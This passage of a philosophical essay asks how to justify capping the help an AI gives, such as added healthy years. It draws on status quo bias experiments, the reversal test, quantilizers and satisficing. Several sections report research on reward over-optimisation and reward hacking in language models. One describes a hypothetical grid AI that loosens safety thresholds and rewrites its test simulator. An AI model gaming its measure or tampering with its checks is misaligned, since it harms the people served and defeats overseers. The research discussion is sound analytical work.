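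These documents are weaker evidence that more help is better for people. Both companies sell AI services, and Askell and Carlsmith say that commercial success is central to Anthropic's mission. The documents' examples also concern individual requests, where it is fairly easy to see what a person loses by being refused. It is much harder to say what a whole society would gain or lose from another year of life.

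One of Anthropic's rules affects how anyone could lower a cap. If Claude decides to help with only part of a task, Askell and Carlsmith want it to make that clear and not pass off weaker work as its best, though it need not give its reasons. By that standard, a medical AI with a two-year cap could stop at two years, but it could not let patients believe that this was the most it could offer.

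## Checking whether people's judgments follow the status quo

The anchoring check works only if the defender of a cap knows whether she would have chosen a correspondingly different limit if the present life span were different. Researchers can avoid relying on her self-knowledge by comparing people with different starting points and checking whether their preferences follow those starting points.

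### Electricity customers in California

Hartman, Doane and Woo (1991), in *Consumer Rationality and the Status Quo*, studied how much households valued a reliable electricity supply. Some of the Californian customers they surveyed had far fewer power cuts than others. Customers in each group ranked six combinations of reliability and price, including the service they already had.

*The Endowment Effect, Loss Aversion, and Status Quo Bias* (Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, 1991) reports that 60.2 per cent of the customers with reliable service ranked their own combination of service and rates first. Only 5.7 per cent preferred the other group's service, although it would have cut their rates by 30 per cent. Of the customers with unreliable service, 58.3 per cent ranked their own combination first, and 5.8 per cent preferred the reliable service at rates 30 per cent higher. If most people thought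 fewer power cuts were worth the extra money, the customers with unreliable service should have been keen to switch; otherwise, those with reliable service should have been.

The two groups had similar incomes and used similar amounts of electricity, so those differences probably don't explain the result. But the households weren't randomly assigned to their service, and they had lived with it for some time. Kahneman and colleagues acknowledge that customers with frequent cuts may have learned to cope with them, or come to enjoy candlelit dinners. A household that never loses power may likewise have filled a large freezer. The survey therefore shows that customers tended to prefer the service they already had, but not that they were wrong to prefer it.

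### Choices with an invented past

A researcher can remove this difficulty by making up the history. For *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988) gave 486 students a series of imaginary decisions. In one, some students read that they had inherited money and had to choose among investments. Others read that much of the inheritance was already in one of those investments, and that moving it would cost almost nothing. Most options attracted more people when they were the status quo. Samuelson and Zeckhauser estimated that if half the students would choose an option from a neutral list of two, about 59 per cent would choose it when it was the status quo.

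Their question about water is the most similar to setting a cap, because it asked for an amount. The students played a commissioner dividing scarce water between a town and nearby farmers. Everyone saw the same figures for water demand, but the amount the town had received in an earlier drought varied between versions of the question.

| Town's earlier allocation (acre-feet) | Average allocation students chose |
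|---|---|
| 100,000 | 153,000 |
| 200,000 | 183,000 |
| 300,000 | 200,000 |

From the first version to the last, the earlier allocation rises by 200,000 and the students' choice rises by 47,000, just under a quarter as much. So the past figure influenced the students, but they didn't simply copy it. They may have had a decent reason to consider it, since a previous commissioner's decision is some evidence of what a town needs. The average human life span is weaker evidence of how long people should live, because nobody chose it.

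In *Revisiting the status quo bias*, Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021) preregistered their plans and repeated four of the other questions with two groups of just over 300 Americans. They found the effect again when people divided a road-safety budget, chose investments or considered job offers from colleges. They found little sign of it when people chose the colour of a new car, although the original students had shown it on that question too.

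Xiao and colleagues suggest that this is because the buyer can change the colour just by telling the dealer, and she knows what she will get. Someone asked about changing jobs can imagine moving costs and unpleasant colleagues that the question never mentioned. If they are right, part of what looks like bias in the other questions is ordinary caution about drawbacks people imagined. An experimenter who asks about longer lives should expect people to imagine drawbacks there too, and should specify what the drawbacks would be.

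### Why would anyone refuse a free gain?

The electricity survey and the water question both involved trade-offs. Customers paid for reliability, and the town's water came from the farmers. But a person who caps life extension at three years is turning down a fourth year that nobody else has to give up. It is not obvious that the status quo bias found in these experiments would make her do that.

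The usual explanation of the bias is loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain. In an experiment described by Kahneman and colleagues, some students received a coffee mug and named the lowest price at which they would sell it, with a median of $7.12. Other students had no mug and chose between getting one and getting money. They faced the same two outcomes as the sellers but valued the mug at only $3.12. Buyers, who would have had to spend their own money, offered $2.87. Most of the gap between sellers and buyers therefore came from the owners' reluctance to give up their mugs.

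Someone with the same reluctance would fight to keep her third year but would readily accept a fourth as a gift. Loss aversion can turn her against the fourth year only if she thinks it would also take something away, such as a familiar pattern of work and retirement. If she does, we can ask her what she would lose. Her answer may be a good reason for the cap, or a small loss that she has counted at double its value.

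### How much people want in a perfect world

Many people turn down free gains, at least in surveys. In *How much is enough in a perfect world?*, Hornsey, Bain and colleagues (2018) asked people to describe their ideal lives as if they could have any amount of health, happiness, freedom and other good things. The first study covered 2,392 people in nine countries and regions. For the second, the abstract gives 6,239 people in 27 countries and regions, but the analysis covers the 5,650 who passed the researchers' checks.

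On scales from 0 to 100, the average ideal was mostly between 70 and 80. In the first study, fewer than one person in ten wanted maximum happiness, and little more than a third wanted complete health. The population average IQ is 100, and the average ideal was about 123 in the first study and between 125 and 128 in the second. In the first study, the median desired lifespan was 90 years with normal ageing and 120 with a pill for eternal youth. With the pill, 29 per cent wanted to live for ever.

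These answers could reflect a real taste for moderation. The top of the happiness scale meant "only happiness, no sadness ever", so someone who wants to be able to grieve for a friend would have good reason to choose less. Living to 90 is also a reasonable choice for someone who expects to be frail in her last years. But people might equally have started from life as they know it and added a bit. The researchers had told them that 100 was the average IQ, and showed them a chart that labelled 130 "above average" and 160 "exceptionally gifted". They also all live in a world where people live for roughly 70 to 85 years. Because their starting points hardly varied, nobody can tell from the answers how much those starting points mattered.

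Some of the moderation may come from how people fill in forms. Most people marked a number below 100 for health, though it is hard to think of a good reason for wanting to be less than completely healthy. Perhaps they thought 100 was unrealistic, even though the question invited them to choose freely.

Differences between cultures count against the simplest form of anchoring, in which people add a fixed number of years to the life span around them. Hornsey and colleagues expected lower ideals in places shaped by traditions such as Buddhism, Confucianism and Hinduism, which they call holistic because they emphasize context, change and the way opposites depend on each other. With the youth pill, the median ideal life was 100 years in those places and 150 elsewhere, in both studies. Russians live roughly a decade less than people in Hong Kong, but in the first study their median ideal was 150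 years and Hong Kong's was 99. Adding a fixed number of years would have made Hong Kong's ideal the higher one.

Ideas about moderation therefore seem to affect what people want, though the effects were small to medium and many people seem to have been guessing, since they gave round numbers. A shared starting point could still lower everyone's answers. The cultural difference also largely disappeared when people described an ideal society instead of an ideal life for themselves. A cap on AI help is a rule for a whole society, so a person's modest hopes for herself are weak evidence that she would impose the same limit on everyone.

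The results also give little support to somebody defending a cap of three years. The median person offered lasting youth wanted to live about 40 years beyond the average life expectancy where the first study took place. That is moderate compared with living forever, but it is more than the 30 years that the cap's defender thinks excessive.

### Reversing the experience machine

Philosophers have argued for decades about another benefit that most people refuse. In 1974 Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give someone any experiences she wanted while she floated in a tank, believing they were real. He expected people to decline a lifetime in it, and many philosophers concluded that people care about reality as well as pleasure.

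Felipe De Brigard suspected that people simply didn't want to leave the life they had. He asked students to imagine that they were already in an experience machine and could leave it. *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (Rowland 2017) reports that 87 per cent would stay if their real life was in a maximum-security prison, and half would stay if they were really a millionaire in Monaco. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* mentions only that the share choosing reality fell to 13 per cent. That figure comes from the prison version, in which three of 24 students chose to leave. The Monaco version is better evidence for De Brigard's suspicion, because half the students stayed even though leaving offered both pleasure and reality.

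De Brigard's reversal makes the machine the familiar life, however, so the status quo now favours the machine. Dan Weijers tried to remove this influence in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013) by inventing a stranger, Boris, who has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality. Boris has to choose one of them for good. About 55 per cent of students recommended the machine, compared with 16 per cent who would enter it in Nozick's original story.

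That is a rise of about 40 percentage points, but only part of it is due to the status quo. In his workshop slides *Experience Machine Experiments*, Weijers (2018) attributes 16 points to removing distractions from the story, 12 to choosing for a stranger, and the last 12 to splitting Boris's past between the two lives. Choosing for a stranger may also weaken a person's attachment to her own present life, so the status quo might explain between 12 and 24 points.

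Rowland noticed that Boris's life in the machine was also much more enjoyable than his real one, so he rewrote the story to make both lives equally happy. He gave the new version to 81 people, and 73 still chose reality, even though neither life was the status quo. This is somewhat encouraging for a defender of caps, because her judgment might also rest on something she values, even if the status quo has influenced it.

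Basil Smith raised a different objection to De Brigard's experiments, which is that someone who leaves the machine for Monaco loses all her friends and relatives, and wanting to keep them is not status quo bias. Weijers tested how much relationships matter by offering people a permanent place in a machine. In one version, 42 per cent of 140 people thought they should accept. In another, where their family and friends were already in machines of their own and out of reach, 68 per cent of 101 people thought so. Weijers wonders whether concern for relationships could explain most or all of the effect that he and De Brigard had attributed to status quo bias.

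The same concern could affect answers about longer lives. A woman who refuses thirty extra years may be picturing herself at her children's funerals, so the question should make clear that her family and friends would get the extra years too.

### Would an AI favour the status quo?

Officials deciding on a cap might well ask an AI for advice, and the AI could be biased too. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) ran 30,000 tests for 30 biases on 20 language models and found evidence of every bias in at least some of the models. They suggest that models probably pick up human biases from training on human writing and feedback.

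Their test for anchoring would be easy to adapt. A model plays a manager who has to decide what percentage of a resource to allocate to a purpose. In one version it chooses a figure. In the other it first answers whether it will allocate more than, for example, 87 per cent. That number carries no information, so if it changes the model's choice, the model is anchoring. To adapt the test to a cap, a researcher would give the model the same facts about an imaginary country many times, changing only the present life span, and see whether its recommendation changed. The country has to be imaginary because the model's training data already includes life spans for real ones.

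The models that Malberg and colleagues tested are now two years old, and their results are a poor guide to any particular model in use today. But such a test costs very little to run, so officials could try it on the model they intend to consult.

An AI might also have omission bias, which Bostrom and Ord describe as preferring a harm from doing nothing to a smaller harm from acting. Such an AI would worry more about a treatment's side effects than about the years people lose without it. It might recommend a low cap without being attached to the present length of life.

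Changing what happens if the AI does nothing can separate a bias towards the status quo from a bias towards inaction. Suppose a safe programme will add ten years to everybody's life unless the AI stops it. An AI that favours the present life span has a motive to step in, whereas one that only prefers inaction will let the programme run. The same scenario would also separate the two biases in people.

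### An experiment on caps themselves

An experiment on AI help could borrow the design of the water question. Each participant reads about an imaginary country where the average healthy lifespan is now 63, 73 or 83 years, a figure the experimenter picks at random. An AI can safely raise that average to any figure up to 113, benefiting everyone equally. The participant then writes down the average at which the AI should stop.

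The highest possible answer has to be the same in every version. If the AI could always add at most fifty years to the present average, people who wanted as much as possible would give higher answers when that average was higher, and would look as if they were following the status quo.

A second random split would account for costs. Half the participants would read that pensions, careers and housing have already adapted to whatever average they choose, at no further expense, and the other half would read nothing about this. The table shows what each explanation predicts, assuming that people told the present average is 73 choose 90 on average, except for those who want the maximum.

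| What guides the answer | Present 63 | Present 73 | Present 83 | If adjustment is free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed idea of a good life span | 90 | 90 | 90 | No change |
| A fixed step up from the present | 80 | 90 | 100 | No change |
| A partial pull, as in the water question | 85 | 90 | 95 | No change |
| Worry about the cost of adjusting | 80 | 90 | 100 | The answers move closer together |
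| Wanting as much as possible | 113 | 113 | 113 | No change |

The row for a partial pull assumes that answers move half as much as the present average does. For the students in the water question, the fraction was about a quarter, which would give 87.5, 90 and 92.5 years here. The experimenter would need about 390 people in each outer group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the 5-year difference between them at the usual 5 per cent significance level, assuming that individual answers have a standard deviation of 25 years.

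If answers follow the present even when adjusting is no burden, that would strengthen the case for status quo bias, but two other explanations would remain. First, people's answers may stay close to any number they have just read. To check this, the experimenter could present the figures 63, 73 and 83 to another group as bus route numbers, leave out the present average, and see whether answers still shift with the number. Second, participants might have a good reason for wanting a community to stay close to the life it knows.

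## Reasons for a cap from error, risk and transition costs

If the defender of the three-year cap would have set a higher limit had people already lived longer, she fails the anchoring check. Her cap may still be right, since a biased person can reach a true conclusion, but she needs a reason why two years is too few and four too many. An engineer or a doctor would probably look for that reason in the harm that extra help can do.

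### When a measure stops tracking well-being

An AI can't aim at well-being without some way of measuring it, such as asking people how satisfied they are with their lives. At first, the easiest way to raise satisfaction scores is to make lives better, so the AI treats chronic pain and finds people work they enjoy. Once it has done most of that, it may be easier to raise scores in other ways, such as persuading people to expect less. Scores then keep rising while lives get worse. This is over-optimisation, which means pursuing an imperfect measure of a goal so hard that the goal itself suffers.

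Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect in language models of the GPT-3 generation. Collecting enough human judgments would have cost too much, so they let one large model stand in for human judgment and called its scores "gold". They trained other models, most of them much smaller, to imitate its preferences. In one set of experiments a language model wrote n answers to a question, and an imitator picked the one it scored highest. As n grew, the gold score of the chosen answer rose and then fell, roughly along the curve

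R(d) = d(α − βd).

R is the gain in gold score over an unselected answer. The distance d measures how far selection has moved the answers from those the model would ordinarily give (the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence). The constant α reflects how useful the imitator's scores are at the start, and β reflects how quickly their errors reduce the gain. The slope of the curve is α − 2βd, so the gain peaks at d = α/(2β). At twice that distance the gain is zero, and beyond it selection gives worse answers than not selecting at all. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000.

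For this method, d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n, where n is the number of answers to choose from, so d grows very slowly as n increases. If the peak were at d = 2, the best n would be about 150, but the gain would not disappear until n reached about 24 million. Overshooting the peak by a little therefore loses little of the gain.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example that helps explain the fall. A model can give three answers. Two are ordinary, and each appears 49 per cent of the time. The third is poor and appears only 2 per cent of the time, but a flaw in the scoring gives it the highest score. If we pick the highest-scoring of 35 answers, the poor one will be among them, and therefore win, about half the time. With 100 answers, it wins about 87 per cent of the time. The nurse who wanted an AI to test only a limited number of anti-ageing drugs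 had the same worry.

The harm can also start early. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports on a legal model trained to raise an imperfect score. Between steps 15 and 45 of a 476-step run, its score improved while its accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50 to 33 per cent. By the end, its answers were longer and used more legal jargon, and its accuracy on a larger test was 43 percentage points lower than before training. If there was a peak, it came so early that a cap set halfway through training would have been far too high.

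An imperfect measure doesn't always produce a peak. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a score that is always too high by the same amount. If everybody overstates their satisfaction by one point, the survey still ranks policies correctly, so an AI can pursue a higher score without limit. Gao and colleagues show that even well-behaved random errors only make the gains smaller than the score suggests and never turn them into losses. A defender of a cap on effort therefore has to argue that the measure's errors are worst among the options with the highest scores, not just that the measure is imperfect.

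Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues prove in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) that for best-of-n selection and some similar methods, true quality has at most one turning point as optimisation increases. Quality may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise, in which case a middle value can be the worst place to stop. This result makes the reversal test more useful for caps on this kind of optimisation. If slightly more and slightly less optimisation would both make things worse, there can't be a higher peak farther away, as there could be for life span.

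Where the peak lies depends on how much the designers know about what people want. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, show that the best amount of optimisation grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons available, each recording which of two answers somebody prefers. Optimising less than that amount wastes possible gains, and optimising more risks over-optimisation. Their experiments ranged from 600 comparisons to 300,000. If all the comparisons are relevant, that 500-fold increase roughly doubles the best amount. So a cap on effort should rise as knowledge of people's preferences improves, though much more slowly than the data accumulates.

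*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives a more general argument for a middle value. It considers an AI with a fixed goal that concerns only outcomes, such as minimising power cuts on an electricity grid. Most cuts happen because safety systems shut equipment down, so a very capable AI might loosen the safety thresholds and rewrite the simulator that tests its work. This would reduce the number of cuts but increase the danger of a catastrophic blackout. Marklund and colleagues prove that under certain conditions a sufficiently capable AI will cause a catastrophe unless its designers specify what they want in impractical detail. They also prove what they call Goldilocks' Law, which says that even with very little of this information, some goal pursued with limited force gives a better outcome than the world before AI.

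The catastrophe result depends heavily on the assumption that learning how good one outcome is reveals nothing about others. They relax this assumption by grouping similar outcomes together, but real preferences have much more structure. Goldilocks' Law implies only that a good limit exists and gives no way to find it. It supports a cap on effort, not on years of life.

### Adding risk to the value of extra years

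Recall the value function ln(1 + c), under which each extra healthy year is worth having but adds less than the one before. Now suppose that longer extensions need stronger treatments, whose side effects may appear only decades later, and that the expected harm from c extra years is c/6. The net value is then

V(c) = ln(1 + c) − c/6.

The slope, 1/(1 + c) − 1/6, is positive below five years and negative above, so the best cap is five years. The table also shows what happens if the risk is half as large.

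| Cap in years | Value of the years | Expected harm, c/6 | Net value | Net value if harm is c/12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.10 | 0.33 | 0.77 | 0.93 |
| 5 | 1.79 | 0.83 | 0.96 | 1.38 |
| 8 | 2.20 | 1.33 | 0.86 | 1.53 |
| 11 | 2.48 | 1.83 | 0.65 | 1.57 |

At the original risk, caps of two and eight years are both worse than a cap of five. That is a good reason to reject both, and it would be just as good if nobody had ever lived at the present average. Halving the risk moves the best cap to eleven years.

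More generally, if each year brings an expected harm of k, the best cap is 1/k − 1. A best cap of three years requires k to be 1/4, and a best cap of thirty requires 1/31. Under these assumptions, a person who wants to stop at three must expect nearly eight times as much harm from each added year as a person who wants to stop at thirty. The exact figures depend on the formula, but with this approach, a vague unease about longer lives becomes a claim about medicine that researchers can investigate.

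A cap based on risk should change when the estimate of risk changes. If a long trial halves the estimated danger and a defender of the cap still insists on the same limit, risk wasn't her main reason. A change in living standards should make no difference unless it changes the risk or the value of the extra years. Suppose better diet and ordinary medicine raise average life expectancy from 73 to 76, while the treatment remains just as dangerous. If she then says the AI should add nothing, she was defending a life span of 76.

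This complicates the anchoring check. If the risk comes from the size of the AI's contribution, the AI should add five years whether people now live to 63 or 83, so the limit will be 68 in one case and 88 in the other. The limit on life span depends on how long people live now, even though the reason for it is the same in both cases.

To justify stopping partway, a risk also has to grow with the amount of help. Suppose the main danger is that criminals steal the AI as soon as a laboratory builds it. That danger is the same whether the AI adds three years or thirty, so it reduces the value of every cap above zero by the same amount. It may be a reason not to build the AI, but once somebody has built it, the danger is no reason to prefer three years to four.

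### Quantilizers and ordinary behaviour

A designer may fear over-optimisation without knowing at what point more optimisation starts to do harm. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed an agent for this situation, called a quantilizer. It starts from a range of ordinary actions, weighted, for example, by how likely a person is to take each one. It ranks them by how well they seem to serve its goal, keeps the best fraction q, and chooses at random among those. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which summarises her work, describes the quantilizer as a compromise between a human and an agent that always takes the highest-ranked action.

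If q is one tenth, discarding the other nine tenths makes each remaining action at most ten times as likely as it ordinarily is, so the expected harm is at most ten times that of ordinary behaviour. In general, the expected harm is at most 1/q times the ordinary level. Suppose one ordinary prescription in 100,000 is disastrous. A medical quantilizer with q = 0.1 would choose a disastrous one at most once in 10,000 prescriptions, even if a flaw in its goal ranked disasters at the top. With q = 0.00001, every prescription it chose could be disastrous. The bound holds even if the designer does not know what the disasters are.

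*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) examines when the quantilizer's guarantee fails. The guarantee requires a limit on how much good an action can do beyond what the agent's goal counts. Without that limit, a few enormously beneficial actions might offset some terrible ones, making ordinary behaviour look acceptable on average, and the quantilizer might select only the terrible ones.

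Carey also tested quantilizers in three simple games where the agent's score didn't match what the designer wanted. In one, a simulated robot scored points for leaning forward, although the designer wanted it to travel. The quantilizers did better on the designer's real goal than agents trained only to maximise the score, which exploited the flaw in every game. But a quantilizer did substantially better than an agent that just imitated human players only in the robot game, and only with q = 0.01. In the other two games, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator.

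The bound also grows quickly over a series of choices. If an agent makes ten successive choices, each from the best tenth of ordinary actions, a particular sequence can be up to ten billion times as likely as in ordinary behaviour. MIRI reports Taylor's finding that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. This is a serious weakness in a research AI, which would have to make thousands of choices to develop a single drug.

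Defining "ordinary" actions by what people already do reintroduces a preference for the status quo. A quantilizer built in 1800 from the habits of physicians would have bled its patients, and limiting harm to ten times the usual level would have given them little protection. It would never have prescribed penicillin, because an action that nobody takes has a probability of zero, and ten times zero is still zero. Arbital raises the same problem for the future, noting that a quantilizer will probably fall short of good long-run outcomes if they are very improbable given the status quo. A treatment that adds thirty years of life is presumably well outside what doctors do now, so an AI built from their behaviour would have a low cap on life span that nobody had deliberately chosen.

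This cap would fail the anchoring check, because if doctors already gave treatments worth ten years, the same design would have the AI choose among those. But its designer can defend staying close to ordinary practice on the grounds that ordinary treatments have safety records. By that reasoning, she should widen the range as new treatments acquire safety records. If she still insists on present practice then, she is relying on familiarity rather than evidence of safety.

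### What remains of evolution and transition costs

Bostrom and Ord consider the argument that evolution has already found the best value for a trait, and they accept it for heart size but not for intelligence. The argument works only if the trait plays the same part in life now as it did for our distant ancestors, and if evolution has had time to find the best value. Evolution can also miss a good design if the intermediate stages are harmful.

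Hardly any of this carries over to AI. Our distant ancestors had no AI, so natural selection couldn't have settled how much AI help is best for people. Still, one of Bostrom and Ord's examples suggests a narrower argument for limits. A taste for sweet food was useful when calories were scarce, but is harmful now that chocolate is always within reach. People may likewise want more flattery, or more relief from effort, than is good for them, because until recently few could get too much of either. An AI that supplied as much as they asked for might harm them, for instance by letting their skills fade from lack of practice. This supports limits where people's appetites are a poor guide to their interests. It doesn't support a limit on healthy years unless the desire to stay alive and well is also a poor guide, which seems doubtful.

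Transition costs are a more promising reason for a cap. Bostrom and Ord accept that switching the United States to the metric system might not be worth the transition costs, even though few people doubt that the metric system is better. But they add that these costs arise only once, while the benefits are permanent. They also point out that schools already rewrite their curricula for trivial reasons, so having to rewrite them for cleverer pupils would not be a strong objection.

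Anyone who defends a three-year cap already accepts some transition costs, since three extra years of life will also strain pensions, so the relevant cost is what a fourth year would add. If the government responds to the first three years by tying the retirement age to life expectancy, the same rule will cover the fourth at little extra expense. If each increase needs new legislation, raising the cap from three years to 30 in one-year steps would take 27 reforms, so transition costs can count against raising a cap slowly as well as against raising it at all.

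AI can both lower and raise these costs. A system able to add thirty years to people's lives could presumably help redesign their pensions. But it would probably be changing work and education at the same time, and a government that could manage any one of these changes might not manage all of them together. Bostrom and Ord designed the double reversal test partly because weighing every such cost against the benefits is so hard.

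### The risks of too little help

Bostrom and Ord argue that enhancement can make the world safer, which matters even to someone who would give up large benefits to avoid risks. Cleverer people might create new dangers, but they would also be better at stopping a pandemic or noticing a threat that nobody has yet understood. An estimate of the risks of more AI help must likewise include the dangers it would remove.

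In the earlier formula, suppose again that each extra year brings an expected harm of 1/6, but the research behind it also reduces the expected harm from other dangers by 1/12. The net expected harm per year is then 1/12, and the best cap rises from five years to eleven. If the research removed as much danger as it created, risk would give no reason for a cap.

How much this matters depends on what the cap limits. A cap on life span alone would leave an AI free to work on vaccines, but a cap on how hard it may search for any treatment would slow that work, and people could die in an epidemic that a less restricted AI would have stopped. Marklund and colleagues, who favour constraining capable systems with fixed goals, accept that constraints reduce the value those systems can produce, and call for ways to reduce the risk without giving up capability.

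A defender of a cap who counts the speculative dangers of a higher cap should also count those of a lower one. The argument doesn't show that more help is always safer, because a pandemic is a danger people understand fairly well, and the failures of a very capable AI may be harder to foresee.

### Backfiring and disagreement about risk

Steve Clarke proposes two revisions to the reversal test. The first is to allow for backfiring, where an attempted change fails and leaves things worse. A person might agree that four healthy years would be better than three and still oppose trying for the fourth because the attempt could backfire. The second is to state the burden of proof more clearly, which Clarke thinks Bostrom and Ord need to do. Once the test allows for backfiring, a person who opposes both raising and lowering a value can meet that burden by explaining why trying to change it would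 probably make things worse.

The risk that AI help will backfire can justify a cap even without diminishing returns. Suppose an AI adds one healthy year at a time. Each attempt either works or permanently wipes out every year gained, and nobody can try again after a failure. An attempt at the fourth year risks three years to gain one, so it is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 3/4. For the tenth year the chance must be above 9/10, and for the thirtieth above 29/30. If every attempt has an 80 per cent chance of working, people should try for the fourth year but have nothing to gain on average by trying for the fifth. With a 95 per cent chance, they should continue to the nineteenth.

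This is a symmetry-breaking reason, because people have more to lose as the gains accumulate. Its strength depends on the treatment. If people lose only the year they were trying to gain when an attempt fails, or if doctors can try again, the reason is much weaker.

Lowering a cap can backfire too. If the government stops a treatment at two years, patients who want a third year may go to an unlicensed clinic that uses an uncapped AI and drugs that have had no trials. Anyone who defends the current cap by arguing that raising it could backfire should also ask how people would respond to a lower one.

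Clarke also argues that the reversal test is pointless where people disagree about risk and no evidence could bring their estimates closer together. Suppose one person rejects a fourth year because they think it would probably end in disaster, and another accepts it because they think the danger is tiny. Asking them both about two years doesn't help, because they already agree that two would be worse than three.

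How often this happens depends on which risks of AI help people can measure. They can measure over-optimisation when they can check the real goal soon afterwards. Researchers found the legal model's decline by testing it on questions they had kept back. Khalaf and colleagues have a method for finding the best amount of optimisation in advance, but it needs a sample of cases where people know both the imperfect score and the true quality. Collecting that sample is feasible for legal questions, but for a treatment meant to improve people's lives over forty years, researchers would have to wait forty years for the true results.

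Clinical trials can measure common side effects, but measuring rare ones takes an enormous number of patients. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none suffers a particular disaster, we can be about 95 per cent confident that its chance is below one in a thousand. To be as confident that the chance is below one in a million, three million patients would have to take the drug without a disaster. Economists can roughly estimate transition costs by comparing countries where people already live longer or retire later, though no country has an average life span of 103.

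Catastrophes that affect everyone are much harder to measure, because there is only one civilisation to test and a failed test can't be repeated. Marklund and colleagues note that designers can usually correct any particular flaw in a goal once they find it, but there are too many possible flaws to find in advance. Two well-informed people's estimates of such a risk could reasonably differ by a factor of ten or more, and Clarke's objection is strongest for these risks.

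Even then, "pointless" seems too strong. Asking the reverse question can show whether each of these people applies her own estimate consistently, even if it can't show whose estimate is right. In the simple model of risk, a three-year cap implies an expected harm of 1/4 from each added year. If someone who defends that cap welcomes a new heart drug that adds a year at the same risk, she should explain why she accepts the risk from the drug but not from the genetic change. She might answer that doctors can withdraw a drug but can't undo a change they have made to everyone's genes.

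Some disagreements also last only because nobody is allowed to gather the evidence. If volunteers received a fourth year and doctors followed them for a decade, both sides would learn something about the danger, although not about the effects on a society where everybody received a fourth year. A defender of the cap worried about risk could support such a trial and promise to reconsider the cap afterwards. A permanent three-year cap with no exceptions would rule out the trial.

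## Reasons for a cap from the idea of having enough

Someone who accepts that an AI could safely and cheaply add thirty healthy years to people's lives may still want it to stop at three, because three would be enough. She thinks 76 years is a good length for a life and that nobody needs more. Her view doesn't depend on a fourth year hurting anybody. Philosophers have developed the idea of enough into views about how much good an agent has to do and how much each person ought to have.

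### What counts as good enough

Economists first recommended satisficing, or settling for a good enough option, to save the time and effort of searching for the best one. Michael Slote turned it into a moral view in *Satisficing Consequentialism* (1984), a symposium with Philip Pettit. On this view, an act can be right if its results are good enough, even if the agent could have achieved better ones. In one of Slote's examples, someone has had a good lunch and isn't hungry, but would enjoy one of the free chocolate bars nearby. If morality always required the best outcome, she would be doing wrong by staying in her chair, which is hard to believe.

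Hurka points out in *Satisficing and Substantive Values* that "good enough" can mean either above an absolute threshold, such as an average life of 76 years, or reasonably close to the best the agent could achieve, such as 80 per cent of the largest possible gain. Suppose an AI can add up to thirty years to an average life of 73 years. It would have to add three years to meet the absolute threshold, or none if the average were already 80. It would have to add 24 to meet the comparative threshold.

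A three-year gain is enough by the comparative standard only if a tenth of the possible gain counts as close to the best. The threshold also rises with the AI's abilities. If an AI could raise life expectancy to the 1,400 years that Bostrom calculated, the threshold would be a gain of nearly 1,100 years. So a defender of the three-year cap needs an absolute threshold. Hurka would also advise her against the comparative one, because it allows someone to relieve only a reasonable percentage of a person's pain even when they could end all of it without sacrificing anything.

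Hurka finds absolute thresholds attractive for happiness. We ought to help people who are miserable, but we have no duty to make contented people ecstatic. This doesn't give us a threshold for length of life. A healthy woman of 76 who is about to die and wants to go on living still lacks something important, however contented her life has been.

Absolute thresholds also look much less plausible for achievement. A Bach or an Einstein could pass any ordinary threshold with little effort, and Hurka thinks it absurd that such a person's duty to develop their talents should end there. His argument is about people's duties regarding their own talents, so it doesn't show that anyone owes them more time. But if extra years are good partly because people can do more with them, it is harder to see why they should stop being valuable at 76.

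### Preventing good outcomes for no reason

Suppose a vaccination programme will raise average life expectancy from 73 to 90 if left alone. The AI that runs the health service could replace it with a weaker programme that raises the average only to 76. The replacement would save no money and benefit nobody. If 76 is good enough, satisficing permits the switch, even though average life expectancy would end up fourteen years lower for no reason. Ben Bradley raised this kind of objection in 2006 and called the problem the gratuitous prevention of goodness.

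A comparative threshold has the same problem. Slater's *Satisficers Still Get Away with Murder!* retells Tim Mulgan's story of a runaway trolley with ten people on board. A bystander could stop it by pushing a heavy sandbag onto the track, but he instead shoots a man whose body stops the trolley. Saving ten people and killing one achieves roughly 90 per cent of the good he could have done, so the murder was permissible if 90 per cent is close enough to the best.

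In the vaccination case, a cap on outcomes is even worse than satisficing, because satisficing allows the AI to replace the programme, while a cap of 76 years requires it to. A defender of the cap can avoid this by capping only the AI's contribution, but must then explain why fourteen extra years are welcome from a vaccination programme and unwelcome from an AI.

Chappell, in *Willpower Satisficing*, tries to rescue satisficing as a moral view by returning to its motivation, which was that always doing the best seemed too much to ask. He therefore excuses an agent from doing better only when that would take too much effort. By effort he means the strain on the will, as in getting oneself to the gym, and not the work of lifting the weights. Let X be the most willpower a person can be morally required to use in a given situation. An act is permissible if and only if no alternative would do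 more good while requiring no more willpower than X or than the act itself requires, whichever is greater. X is the amount of willpower a person must be willing to use to count as adequately concerned about others.

This view correctly implies that the AI must leave the vaccination programme alone, because doing so takes no more willpower than replacing it and does more good.

Slater replies that the rule still permits too much. In one example, someone can save one or both of two children from a collapsing building, but only by letting it crush her arms. Morality presumably doesn't require such a sacrifice. But if she makes it, she should save both children, and Chappell's rule requires this as long as saving the second takes no extra effort. Slater then supposes that the second child has a cold, which the rescuer would rather not catch. Saving both is now very slightly harder, so the rule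 lets her give up her arms and save only one.

An AI that stops at three years when a tiny extra effort would produce thirty is in a similar position. Chappell thinks it is never permissible to do a little good when slightly more effort would do a huge amount, so Slater's case is awkward for his own view.

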